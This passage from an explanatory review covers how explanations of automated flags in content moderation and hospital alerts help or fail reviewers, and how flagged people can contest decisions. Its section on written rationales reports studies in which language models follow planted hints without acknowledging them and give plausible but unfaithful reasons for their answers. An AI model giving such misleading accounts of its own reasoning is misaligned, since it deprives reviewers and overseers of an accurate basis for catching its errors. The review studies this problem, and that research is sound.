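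This kind of resemblance can be weak evidence that a post breaks the rules. For its Bluesky benchmark, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* took the 1,000 unmoderated posts closest in meaning to posts Bluesky had labelled as harmful, and judged only 34.6% of them to be violations. The figure is lower than it would be for all similar posts, because the sample left out those Bluesky had already moderated.

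Retrieved cases explain a flag only if the system used them to produce it. Similar cases picked out after the decision may help justify the flag, but they don't show how the system produced it. The same study tested models that used past decisions instead of the written policy. The best version did about as well as models with the full policy, scoring 0.59 against 0.60 on F1, a measure that combines the share of violations found with the share of flags that were correct.

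A cited policy clause identifies the rule the operator thinks the post broke. A classifier with one output for each category supplies the clause automatically, while a language model can quote one on request. In the Bluesky study, the researchers asked models for a short justification and supporting excerpts from a policy with 177 rules. Gemma 4 never cited half of the rules, and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%. When the models disagreed over whether a post was rude or safe, Gemma more often quoted the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often quoted the exceptions. A moderator who saw both would know what the dispute was about, but one who saw only Gemma's clause might not think to look for an exception.

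Category labels can be too coarse to help. *Policy Over Purpose* tested moderation models on 300 posts containing slurs, some hostile and some reclaimed (used with pride or affection by members of the targeted group). Llama Guard 3 gave "hate" as the category for the great majority of the posts it flagged, and the categories were largely the same for hostile and reclaimed uses. A moderator could not tell from the "hate" label which kind of use a post contained.

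### Written rationales and faithfulness

A language model produces a rationale the same way it produces any other text, by generating one word after another from the prompt and what it has already written. Nothing in this procedure requires the rationale to describe what caused the flag, even though it reads like an answer to "why did you flag this?"

A plausible explanation sounds convincing, but it is faithful only if it describes what drove the output. A model might remove the warning post and write that the post "threatens to come to someone's home". If the model would have kept the same post from an older account, this explanation is plausible but unfaithful because it omits the account's age. Faithfulness also differs from accuracy, because a faithful explanation can reveal a bad reason for a correct flag.

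*Policy Over Purpose* gives reason to be cautious about moderation rationales. It compared a bare instruction with one that defined reclaimed and derogatory uses. With the definitions, rationales for both verdicts used many of the supplied terms. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became one of the two most prominent terms in rationales for *derogatory* verdicts. The definitions improved some models' verdicts and worsened others', so fluent use of the policy's language did not show that a model had applied the policy well. Different models also wrote very similar rationales even when their verdicts differed.

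Researchers cannot read a model's reasons directly, so they test whether an explanation is faithful to those reasons by changing the input. One test removes a fact that the explanation cites and checks whether the answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 medical exam questions. Removing a single stated reasoning step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) ran a similar test on six other models with 150 questions and found that 23.3% of the cited clinical concepts affected the answer.

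These percentages probably understate how often the cited facts mattered. Suppose the invented hospital lowered its threshold from 5 to 3. The 74-year-old's score of 6 would still be at least 3 if any one input were removed, so by this test none of the inputs mattered, even though together they produced the whole score. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer, which could also explain why Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts mattered less for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). They attribute this difference to shortcuts. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to such tests more generally, partly because even an unrelated change to the prompt can affect a language model's performance.

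Hint tests avoid the problem of redundant clues. The researcher adds a suggestion such as "the correct answer is option B" and checks whether the model switches its answer to B and whether its explanation mentions the hint. When Afolabi and colleagues hinted at a wrong option, the models chose it in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that the study was small and used only multiple-choice questions. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

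*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, mentioned an influential cue more often than ordinary models, which rarely did. But the rate varies widely among reasoning models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites a 2025 test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In Young's own test of 12 open-weight models, the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a moderator or nurse who receives only the final answer gets less information about what influenced it.

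*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that some researchers have found written reasoning to be usually faithful when a model needs it to do the task. This offers limited reassurance in moderation, because a model probably doesn't need written reasoning to react to threatening words.

The best evidence in favour of rationales comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave other language models the answer of the model under test, with or without its explanation, and asked them to predict its answer to a slightly different case. Their measure is

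gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30% of the possible improvement. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, including patients with suspected heart disease, this share ranged from 11% to 37% for 18 models. A model's own explanations helped more than those that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for it.

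However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Each rationale looked reasonable on its own.

Mayne and colleagues' result is compatible with the poor results on removal and hints, because explanations can omit an important influence and still improve predictions on average. But a reviewer has only one rationale and cannot tell from its wording whether it is misleading.

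### When explanations disagree

Two methods can also give different reasons for the same output, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often run into it. Most of them compared the leading features, their order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output. The researchers' simplest measure is the overlap between two lists of the k most important features:

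agreement = (number of features in both lists) / k.

If SHAP lists breathing, lactate and pulse while LIME lists breathing, pulse and age, the agreement is 2/3. The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

Agreement between explanation methods can be much lower on medical text. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared five methods, and even the closest pair, SHAP and LIME, had an average agreement of only 0.31. Explanations were less stable when the model was less confident, and when no clinical term dominated, the weight spread to minor grammatical words. Explanations may therefore be least dependable in the doubtful cases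 where reviewers most want help.

Some explanations seem to conflict but don't. SHAP gives age a share of the invented score but no share of the alert, and both results are correct because they explain different outputs. When two methods measure the same thing, developers can train the model so that the methods agree more often, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. That would reduce confusion among reviewers, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

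Clinicians may worry less than data scientists do when explanation methods disagree. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them two real cases from a model that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will trigger an early warning score. Each case came with two lists of three contributing factors, produced by different explanation methods. In one case, the top factor on one list was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, and the other list left it out. In the other case, both lists included the vital sign but ranked it differently.

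These differences did not much concern the clinicians, as long as the prediction was accurate. They would examine the patient either way, and one senior doctor said that different pieces of evidence often support the same conclusion. This response is sensible when an alert's main purpose is to send someone to the bedside. But the prediction was correct in both cases, so the study cannot show how clinicians would respond to conflicting reasons for a wrong flag.

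Twelve of the 14 said that they trusted a tool more when it matched their own thinking. This favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. If the model has relied on something irrelevant, a clinician will find a faithful explanation strange and see nothing wrong with an unfaithful one that lists a familiar vital sign.

### Models that people can read

Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build readable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterward. A separate explanation cannot match an opaque model everywhere, she reasons, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and users don't know when. She also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. On structured records with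 meaningful variables, carefully built simple models often perform about as well as complex ones.

The invented hospital's score shows the appeal of this position, because a nurse can redo the sum without SHAP and see that the age point made no difference.

Rudin's claim concerns readable models fitted to data. One reply is that complex models are often more accurate in practice. At Yale, eCART's flags were correct nearly twice as often as those from NEWS when both caught about half of the deteriorations. This comparison does not refute her claim, because experts chose the weights in NEWS by judgment.

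Rudin's argument also depends on variables that mean something by themselves, such as a breathing rate. The meaning of a word in a post depends on context, so a short list of readable rules would struggle to separate a threat from a quoted threat. Her case is therefore much stronger for ward scores than for moderation, and a hospital that buys an opaque score should ask the vendor how much more accurate it is than a well-built readable one. Readable models can also make mistakes harder for people to spot, according to a study that Krishna and colleagues cite, and a nurse who can see that age adds one point still doesn't know whether one point is the right amount.

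### What else a reviewer needs

Explanations start from the data in the system, so the reviewer also needs to know how good the data are. An alert should show when and how someone took each reading. If the lactate result is missing, a point score may give it zero points and make the patient look safer, while a learned model may fill in a typical value. SHAP could then attribute part of the score to a lactate level that nobody measured.

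The reviewer also needs to know what the tool is for. One doctor in Rahman and colleagues' study would trust the tool to list which patients to see first but not to choose a drug dose. A moderation model tested for sorting a queue may likewise be unsuitable for removing posts without review. Nine of the study's 14 clinicians called for evidence that a tool works and is useful in practice, and one wanted results from a hospital like their own.

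Six asked for some indication of certainty or possible bias. Local results are uncertain when they come from few cases. If 16 of a hospital's 114 flags were correct, the long-run share could plausibly be from about 9% to 22%. A single score can be uncertain too. The 74-year-old's alert could include a warning to the nurse that one miscounted breath might reverse it.

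## Whether explanations help reviewers catch wrong flags

An explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake, but it can also make her less likely to look for one. If an alert shows that a breathing rate of 28 set it off, a nurse might recount the patient's breaths and get 16, or she might decide that fast breathing is a good reason for an alert and not recount. To learn which happens more often, researchers have to give reviewers some wrong flags and compare their decisions with and without explanations.

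### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following correct flags and rejecting wrong ones. Suppose a platform sends the same 100 flagged posts to two moderators, Ana and Ben. Sixty break the rules and 40 do not. Each moderator accepts 70 flags and rejects 30.

| | Moderator accepts the flag | Moderator rejects the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Flag is correct (60 posts) | Ana 58, Ben 42 | Ana 2, Ben 18 |
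| Flag is wrong (40 posts) | Ana 12, Ben 28 | Ana 28, Ben 12 |

Two moderators, Ana and Ben, each agree with the software 70% of the time, but Ana is much better at telling correct flags from wrong ones. She accepts 97% of the correct flags and only 30% of the wrong ones. Ben accepts 70% of both, which is no better than accepting 70% of flags at random. Measuring appropriate reliance therefore requires two figures, one for correct flags and one for wrong flags.

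Overall accuracy is as poor a measure of reviewers as it is of detectors. A nurse who rejected all 114 of the earlier ward flags would be right 86% of the time but would miss all 16 deteriorating patients. Rejecting a flag here means concluding that the patient is stable, so a nurse who visits the patient to check isn't over-relying on the flag.

We can't fill in the table from trust ratings either, because they measure a reviewer's general attitude to the tool. Ana and Ben might both rate their trust in it at 5 out of 7.

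Much of the research on explanations doesn't show whether they help reviewers catch wrong flags. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 user studies and noted that most papers in the field measure understanding, trust and performance. Performance can include accuracy, but accuracy answers the question only if researchers report results for wrong predictions separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so a participant who accepted all of it would have scored perfectly.

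### Wrong advice with an explanation attached

The largest of the medical experiments described here did include wrong advice. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

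All the clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, with 73.0% accuracy. They then assessed six more with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations based on the X-ray images.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
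|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased models. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations could have done slight harm or recovered more than half of the loss. Clinicians gained 4.4 points when the standard model's predictions came with explanations, but most of that gain came from the predictions. The explanations added only 1.5 points, which could be chance.

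The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These highlights could have warned clinicians about the bias. To use that warning, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, realise that bone density has little to do with the diagnosis, and then make the diagnosis without the model's help. Many clinicians may not have reached the last step. The experiment tested only image-based explanations, on written cases, with models from 2022, so it doesn't show whether a written rationale from a newer model would do better.

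A smaller study of brain scans also found little benefit from explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans three times, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction plus an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the explanation was added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. These are overall accuracy figures, so they don't show how often the surgeons rejected wrong predictions.

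*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed the cases of ten past COVID-19 patients. For each case, they saw software's prediction of whether the patient needed a hospital bed or could go home, along with three explanations, one of them from SHAP. Half of the predictions were wrong, yet the clinicians agreed with 86% on average.

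The ten clinicians made 100 judgments and agreed with the software in 86. Only 50 of the predictions were correct, so the clinicians accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

The study does not show that the explanations caused clinicians to agree with wrong predictions. Every clinician saw explanations in every case, so there was no comparison group. The researchers also did not ask clinicians for a judgment before showing them the prediction, so some may have reached the same wrong answer on their own. The software's five correct predictions all came first, which gave clinicians reason to trust it before its first mistake.

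Bergomi and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic. Many of these patients were probably borderline, so a clinician who disagreed with the original decision wasn't necessarily mistaken. Automation bias could explain some of the high agreement, but the result doesn't show how much.

The study is better evidence against relying on clinicians' descriptions of their own attitudes. Two of the ten clinicians described themselves as sceptical of AI, yet each agreed with 90% of the predictions. Five of the ten predictions were wrong, so each must have accepted at least four wrong ones.

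### Errors that a reviewer can check

Reviewers did better in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which studied child-welfare hotline workers who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Software gave each case a risk score, but a fault made it miscalculate some inputs about the family's history, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. The workers were more likely to send a case for investigation if its score was too low, which suggests they had noticed risks missing from the score.

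Their choices also seem to have been good. When the displayed score was 11 to 15 but should have been higher, social workers opened a case after more than half of their investigations. Across all investigations, the share of families that received services or already had an open case rose from 37% before the software was introduced to 44% afterward. Other changes over the same period could have contributed to that rise, and a social worker's decision to open a case does not prove that a child was in danger.

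The call workers could look up the correct information in the agency's records, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. This gave them an important advantage over the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, who had information beyond the X-ray, but no single fact that would have shown the model was wrong. The clinicians had to make a difficult diagnosis and then trust their own judgment over the software's.

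This is a reasonable hypothesis about the results, although the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it. If it is right, an explanation should make a false alert easier to catch when it comes from a miscounted breathing rate than when it comes from a poor interpretation of accurate readings, provided that the nurse can recount the breaths.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested how 16 clinicians in China used and checked a tool called AICare. The tool predicted whether dialysis patients would die within a year and whether women expecting twins or more would give birth early. It showed how the patient's risk had changed over time, the factors that contributed most, and a summary written by a language model. Each clinician assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary display of the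 same records.

The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight clinicians. Accuracy was 72.5% with AICare and 62.5% without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.62). The five senior clinicians improved from 56% to 80%, while the three junior ones fell from 73% to 60%, but a single case changed a clinician's score by 20 points. The model was correct in eight of the ten cases, so a clinician who accepted every prediction would have scored 80%. Because only two predictions were wrong, the study could hardly test whether clinicians would catch errors.

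Confidence rose significantly, from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5. This is concerning if accuracy didn't also rise, because a confident reviewer may be less willing to reconsider a wrong decision.

In screen recordings from 12 participants, clinicians with more than five years of experience checked AICare more actively than junior clinicians did. They inspected individual points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often and compared different views of the data about four times as often. They also took longer per case with AICare (132 seconds) than without it (114 seconds), though this difference wasn't significant. Only three of the 12 were junior, and Bergomi and colleagues found the opposite trend, in which more experienced clinicians agreed more often with the software in their study. A reviewer's experience therefore isn't enough to tell whether they catch errors.

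In the interviews, clinicians objected when they compared an explanation with medical knowledge or the patient's record and found a conflict. One chief physician distrusted AICare because it gave too much weight to cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, in a context where she thought it made little medical sense. Another noticed that the written summary cited a digestive disease when the value in the record was zero. A senior nurse suspected that the model overemphasised uric acid.

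Zhu and colleagues also conclude that experts challenge the system most in ambiguous cases and when missing a sign would be especially dangerous. This is plausible, but their main evidence is interviews with four additional clinicians, one of them a medical student and none with more than ten years of experience.

Checking whether an explanation makes medical sense catches strange reasons, but it can miss a wrong prediction that comes with ordinary ones, such as a miscounted breathing rate. Clinicians can also reject a correct prediction because the model used an unfamiliar pattern. But when AICare emphasised sodium and parathyroid hormone instead of the indicators one doctor in the study usually watched, she said she would look into the research.

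### Faster decisions and better ratings

Content moderators work under time pressure, so researchers often care about how quickly moderators decide. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested explanations with professional moderators. Structured explanations reduced decision time by 7.4%. Moderators often ignored generic explanations, which had no effect on their speed.

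This is useful evidence about the form of an explanation. A moderator learns nothing about a post from a notice that the platform forbids threats, so she has little reason to read it. A breakdown that marks the threatening words, the person who wrote them and the person they target could help her see that the user is quoting someone else. But a 7.4% time saving is only about four seconds on a one-minute decision, and faster decisions can be worse, for example if a moderator saves time by accepting every highlighted phrase as a violation.

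Other researchers have tried to give reviewers reasons to doubt the software. In *CHORAL*, Koh, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps psychiatrists anticipate how a patient will do before the next appointment. It uses data such as sleep, movement and phone use, and the patient's answers to short questionnaires. Four language-model agents separately assess depression, anxiety, stress and sleep. Another agent combines their assessments, and the four then review the result and can object that it exaggerates or omits something. The clinician can read the objections and the evidence for them.

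Twenty-two psychiatry clinicians each reviewed two cases with CHORAL and two with a simpler system, in which a single agent produced all the assessments at once. They rated both systems on 13 questions, using a scale from 1 to 7. After correction for the number of comparisons, CHORAL did significantly better on four:

- Identifying alternative interpretations rose from 4.25 to 5.41.
- Finding grounds to challenge the system's judgment rose from 4.45 to 5.07.
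- Telling what to rely on from what to verify rose from 4.61 to 5.11.
- Having evidence to support a clinical assessment rose from 4.75 to 5.20.

The other nine ratings did not clearly improve, including those for overall usefulness, setting priorities for follow-up, tracing the evidence, fitting into existing work, and the risk of an inappropriate judgment. The rating for the amount and organisation of information fell slightly, from 4.70 to 4.50, which could be due to chance.

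Clinicians' comments help explain the improvements. One said that with the single agent, he could disagree with the conclusion but had to work out for himself which part of the reasoning he disagreed with. CHORAL's disagreements gave clinicians a specific claim to compare with the patient's data. This helps anyone who wants to contest a flag, because an objection such as "this interpretation is too strong for the sleep data" is easier to investigate than a general feeling of doubt.

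But the ratings don't show that anyone corrected an error. The clinicians never learned what happened to the patients, and Koh and colleagues did not measure whether the clinicians accepted correct predictions and rejected wrong ones. A clinician might find good grounds for challenging a correct prediction. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings show how well supported the clinicians felt, not whether their reliance on the system matched its accuracy.

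Both systems were often wrong in a separate test on data from 74 college students. Only 29% of CHORAL's warnings that a low level of symptoms would become high were right, compared with 22% of the single agent's. CHORAL also missed 60% of the changes for the worse. Clinicians still gave both systems fairly good marks for a low risk of inappropriate judgment (5.43 for CHORAL and 5.32 for the single agent).

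Showing the agents' debate can also reassure people who don't follow it. One clinician said she probably wouldn't read every exchange, but felt more comfortable knowing that several agents had checked the answer. But all the agents use the same model and may share its mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent doctors.

### Asking the reviewer to judge first

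Most of these tools show a verdict and an explanation together, so the reviewer starts with the software's verdict and has to find a reason to reject it. Several alternatives are designed to make her think about the case before she sees the verdict, or to avoid giving her one.

In a judge-first design, the reviewer records her own decision, sees the software's output, and then keeps or changes her decision. A moderator would first read the warning post without a "threat" label or highlighted words and decide whether it broke the rules. If she decided to keep the post up, she would then compare the label with her own judgment, which would already take into account the words "Careful" and "Block him." The software can also add some unflagged posts to her queue, since a moderator who knows that every post there was flagged already knows the software's output.

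The design is harder to use with hospital alerts, because the alert may be the only reason the nurse is thinking about the patient. A hospital could instead send her to the bedside without the score, ask her to record the patient's condition, and then show her the details. This would be dangerous if she needed the details to act quickly.

When clinicians judge first, researchers can also tell those who were already wrong from those who changed a correct decision because of the software. Bergomi and colleagues recommend that future studies record decisions before and after clinicians see an explanation, which would fill one of the main gaps left by their own study.

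A simpler design delays the output for a short time or shows it only on request. This gives the reviewer a chance to form an opinion first but doesn't require it. A busy moderator might just wait for the output, in which case the delay slows the review with no benefit.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested these designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide before seeing it, wait for it, or ask for it than when it came with an ordinary explanation. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, which is another reason not to choose a design by its ratings. The experiment supports trying these designs in hospitals and on platforms, but the participants were making decisions about food, so it doesn't show how well the designs would work in either setting.

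*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) suggests a larger change, in which software stops recommending an answer and instead gives evidence for and against each option the reviewer is considering. For the quoted threat, the screen might list "I'm coming tonight" as evidence of a violation, and the quotation marks, "Careful" and "Block him" as evidence of a warning. The second list would make it hard for the reviewer to miss the innocent interpretation.

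This approach suits an investigation better than an alarm, because an alarm has to interrupt someone, and the interruption itself implies that something is wrong. Software that must produce arguments on both sides can also make a weak case look stronger than it is, especially if a language model writes them. CHORAL comes close to this design because it shows disagreements, but it still gives an overall assessment. Its users valued the objections but doubted that they would have time to read the full discussion during an appointment. Several preferred to see only where the agents disagreed, what had changed and what remained uncertain.

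The main drawback of all these designs is the time they take. Suppose Ben spends a minute on each post and judging first adds 15 seconds, so his 100 posts take 25 minutes longer. If he rejects 20 of the 40 wrong flags instead of 12, the platform spends about three extra minutes for each additional post it correctly leaves up. That could be worthwhile for a person whose warning would otherwise disappear. But for a platform that reviews a million flags a day, the same 15 seconds would add more than 4,000 hours of work daily.

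An operator could reserve judge-first review for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as closing an account, and for cases in which the reviewer can check something the software didn't use. It could also use judge-first review on a random sample of ordinary flags and have experienced reviewers determine the right answers later. This would show how many wrong flags its reviewers accept and whether they would have made the same mistakes without the software.

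## What it means to contest a flag and what evidence can defeat one

Contesting a flag means claiming that it is wrong and giving evidence that the operator has to answer. If the nurse who gets the alert about the 74-year-old simply closes it, she has overridden it. She may have a good reason, but nobody has to respond to it, and the record still shows a breathing rate of 28. If she counts the patient's breaths, gets 18, and reports the earlier reading as a mistake, she has contested the flag.

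The user who lost her warning post can appeal by pressing a button to request a review, without giving any evidence. If she adds a screenshot of the man's original messages, she also contests the flag. She could instead seek recourse by posting the warning again without the quotation. That might get it past the classifier, but she would be treating the removal as correct and her post as what needed to change.

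*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting, which aims to change a past one. The two need different information. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have earned her an interview can look for an internship, but she has no reason to think the rejection was wrong. If she learns that she would have got the interview had she been white, she can't change that, but she has strong grounds for a complaint.

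Huang and Grote also distinguish contesting one decision from asking whether anyone should use the model at all. Developers and operators have to answer the second question, with evidence about everyone the model affects. When people contest a decision they received, they have to find the error.

Contesting a flag is usually easier for a reviewer than for the person flagged. The nurse can see the record, examine the patient and ignore the alert, while the patient may not know there was an alert. On a platform, the user knows where the quoted words came from but doesn't know the score. The moderator may see the score but not the messages that would clear the user.

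### From expert feedback to information for patients

*Designing Contestability* (Hirsch, Merced and colleagues, 2017), an early proposal aimed at professionals, is about software that assesses and trains psychotherapists. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) summarise that paper's advice as deploying the system in phases, improving it with feedback from expert users, letting those users trace a summary score back to the data behind it, and recording their disagreements.

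Ploug and Holm object that this approach covers how a system is designed but not what a patient can demand after a diagnosis. They argue that a right to disagree is useless without information, and identify four things a patient should be able to contest. The last column below applies their list to the invented hospital.

| What the patient can contest | Information the hospital must be able to give | The 74-year-old's alert |
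|---|---|---|
| Use of personal data | Types of data and their sources | A nurse's count of breaths, a laboratory's lactate result, an age from the record |
| Possible bias | Training data, who labelled it, and tests for bias | Who chose the points, and whether anyone compared errors between groups of patients |
| Performance | Performance and how it was tested, key inputs, alternatives, and what would prompt reconsideration | How often a score of 5 precedes deterioration, and that a rate below 25 would cancel the alert |
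| Division of labour | What the software did, what staff did, and who is responsible | The software raised the alert, and a doctor chose the treatment |

The full list has 13 items. Under Ploug and Holm's proposal, a hospital must always tell patients when it has used advice from AI. It must also have the rest of the information ready, but need only explain it to people who contest the advice. They argue that this wouldn't make the software less accurate, because nobody has to be able to follow its calculation step by step. It would cost money, mainly to collect the information and train staff to explain it.

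The list is a good guide to what a patient should ask, but it mostly does not specify which answers would defeat a diagnosis. Only a few items, such as the key inputs and the conditions for reconsideration, concern her own case rather than the system's general record. Ploug and Holm also suggest that requirements should be stricter where interests conflict, as in lending. By the same reasoning, a platform that removes posts for its own purposes should face stricter requirements than a hospital that is trying to help its patients.

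*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023), a framework for designing whole systems, takes a broader view of contestability. Huang and Grote quote its definition, in which contestability protects people against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust decisions by "ensuring the possibility of human intervention". They prefer a narrower definition because information showing that a model is fit for a whole population may not help one person dispute one decision.

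### Three meanings of a correct decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should make an operator reverse a decision by the operator's own standards. They start by separating three decisions about person i, where 1 means a flag and 0 means no flag:

- Normatively correct: d\*(i) = y.
- Epistemically correct: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise.
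- Actual: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

Let y be 1 if the person has the property the operator cares about, for example if the patient will deteriorate. The person's true measurements are x, and p(x) is the true probability of the property among people with those measurements. As before, τ is the threshold. The operator has only the recorded measurements x̃ and a model's estimate p̂, and either can be wrong.

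Suppose the hospital wants an alert whenever the risk exceeds 5%, and its point score roughly estimates that risk. The 74-year-old is really breathing 18 times a minute, and 2% of patients with the same true measurements deteriorate, so the epistemically correct decision is no alert. The actual decision is an alert, because the record wrongly shows 28 breaths. If the patient then deteriorates because of unnoticed bleeding, the normatively correct decision was also an alert, although the hospital had no good grounds for it.

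Freiesleben and colleagues count a decision as correct if it follows the principles the operator has adopted, whether or not those principles are fair. They chose this standard on practical grounds, because most disputes never reach a court and an operator who is committed to a principle should be willing to reverse a decision that violates it.

They then describe four levels of error that a person might establish:

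| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't match the truth about the person | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't match what the person's true measurements warrant | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some similar case | A counterfactual or Anchors rule that conflicts with a correct intuition |
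| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar case | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |

If the recorded data are accurate, epistemic contestability implies both of the levels below it, because a wrong decision about this person is also a wrong decision about someone in her neighbourhood and requires a wrong estimate. Normative contestability doesn't follow this pattern. If a patient with a true risk of 90% stays well, her flag was normatively incorrect even though nobody made an error in estimating the risk. The ranking therefore reflects how strong a reason each level gives for reversing the decision.

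### Why a strange explanation is not enough

Many researchers have hoped that people could contest decisions by comparing explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on 800 German credit records and tested it on another 200. It rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. LIME also showed that asking for more money made approval more likely for this applicant.

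The suspicion that something was wrong with this model would be justified. It was a decision tree that the researchers had let grow without limit. It was correct for 68% of test cases, when approving everyone would have been correct for about 70%. But the strange result doesn't show that the applicant should have got the loan, because perhaps the model should have rejected both requests.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this problem is general, even if the person's intuition is right. Suppose each case has a value x between 0 and 1 that equals its true probability of harm, and the operator wants to flag cases above 0.5. The model used in their proofs estimates this probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so above 0.5 its estimate falls as the real risk rises. A woman at 0.70 gets an estimate of 0.60 and is flagged. She learns from a counterfactual that someone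 at 0.76 would get an estimate of 0.48 and no flag. She is right that such similar cases deserve the same decision and that the model made a mistake, but the mistake was failing to flag the other person, and her own flag is correct.

LIME gives even weaker grounds for contesting a flag. If LIME matches the model closely enough and shows that faster breathing lowers a patient's predicted risk, a nurse can infer that some of the model's estimates are wrong. But those errors may not change any decision. In the same example, the estimates for everyone between 0.55 and 0.65 fall when they should rise, but these people's true and estimated risks are all above 0.5, so their flags are correct.

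With Anchors, a person might compare the rule that the model treats as sufficient for a flag with a reason that she considers sufficient for no flag. If enough cases satisfy both, the model must be wrong about some of them. Freiesleben and colleagues show that the decision about her could still be correct, but in their example the person falls just outside the range that the reason covers. If the reason is sound and applies to her case, the decision about her is wrong, and she doesn't need Anchors to show it. For example, if a platform's policy always allows people to quote a threat as a warning, the user only has to show that she did so.

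Intuitions can also be wrong. Any threshold separates some cases that are almost identical, so even a perfect model will sometimes flag one patient and not another whose respiratory rate differs by one breath per minute. Freiesleben and colleagues mention lenders who treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, which is justified because only the 18-year-old can legally sign a loan agreement.

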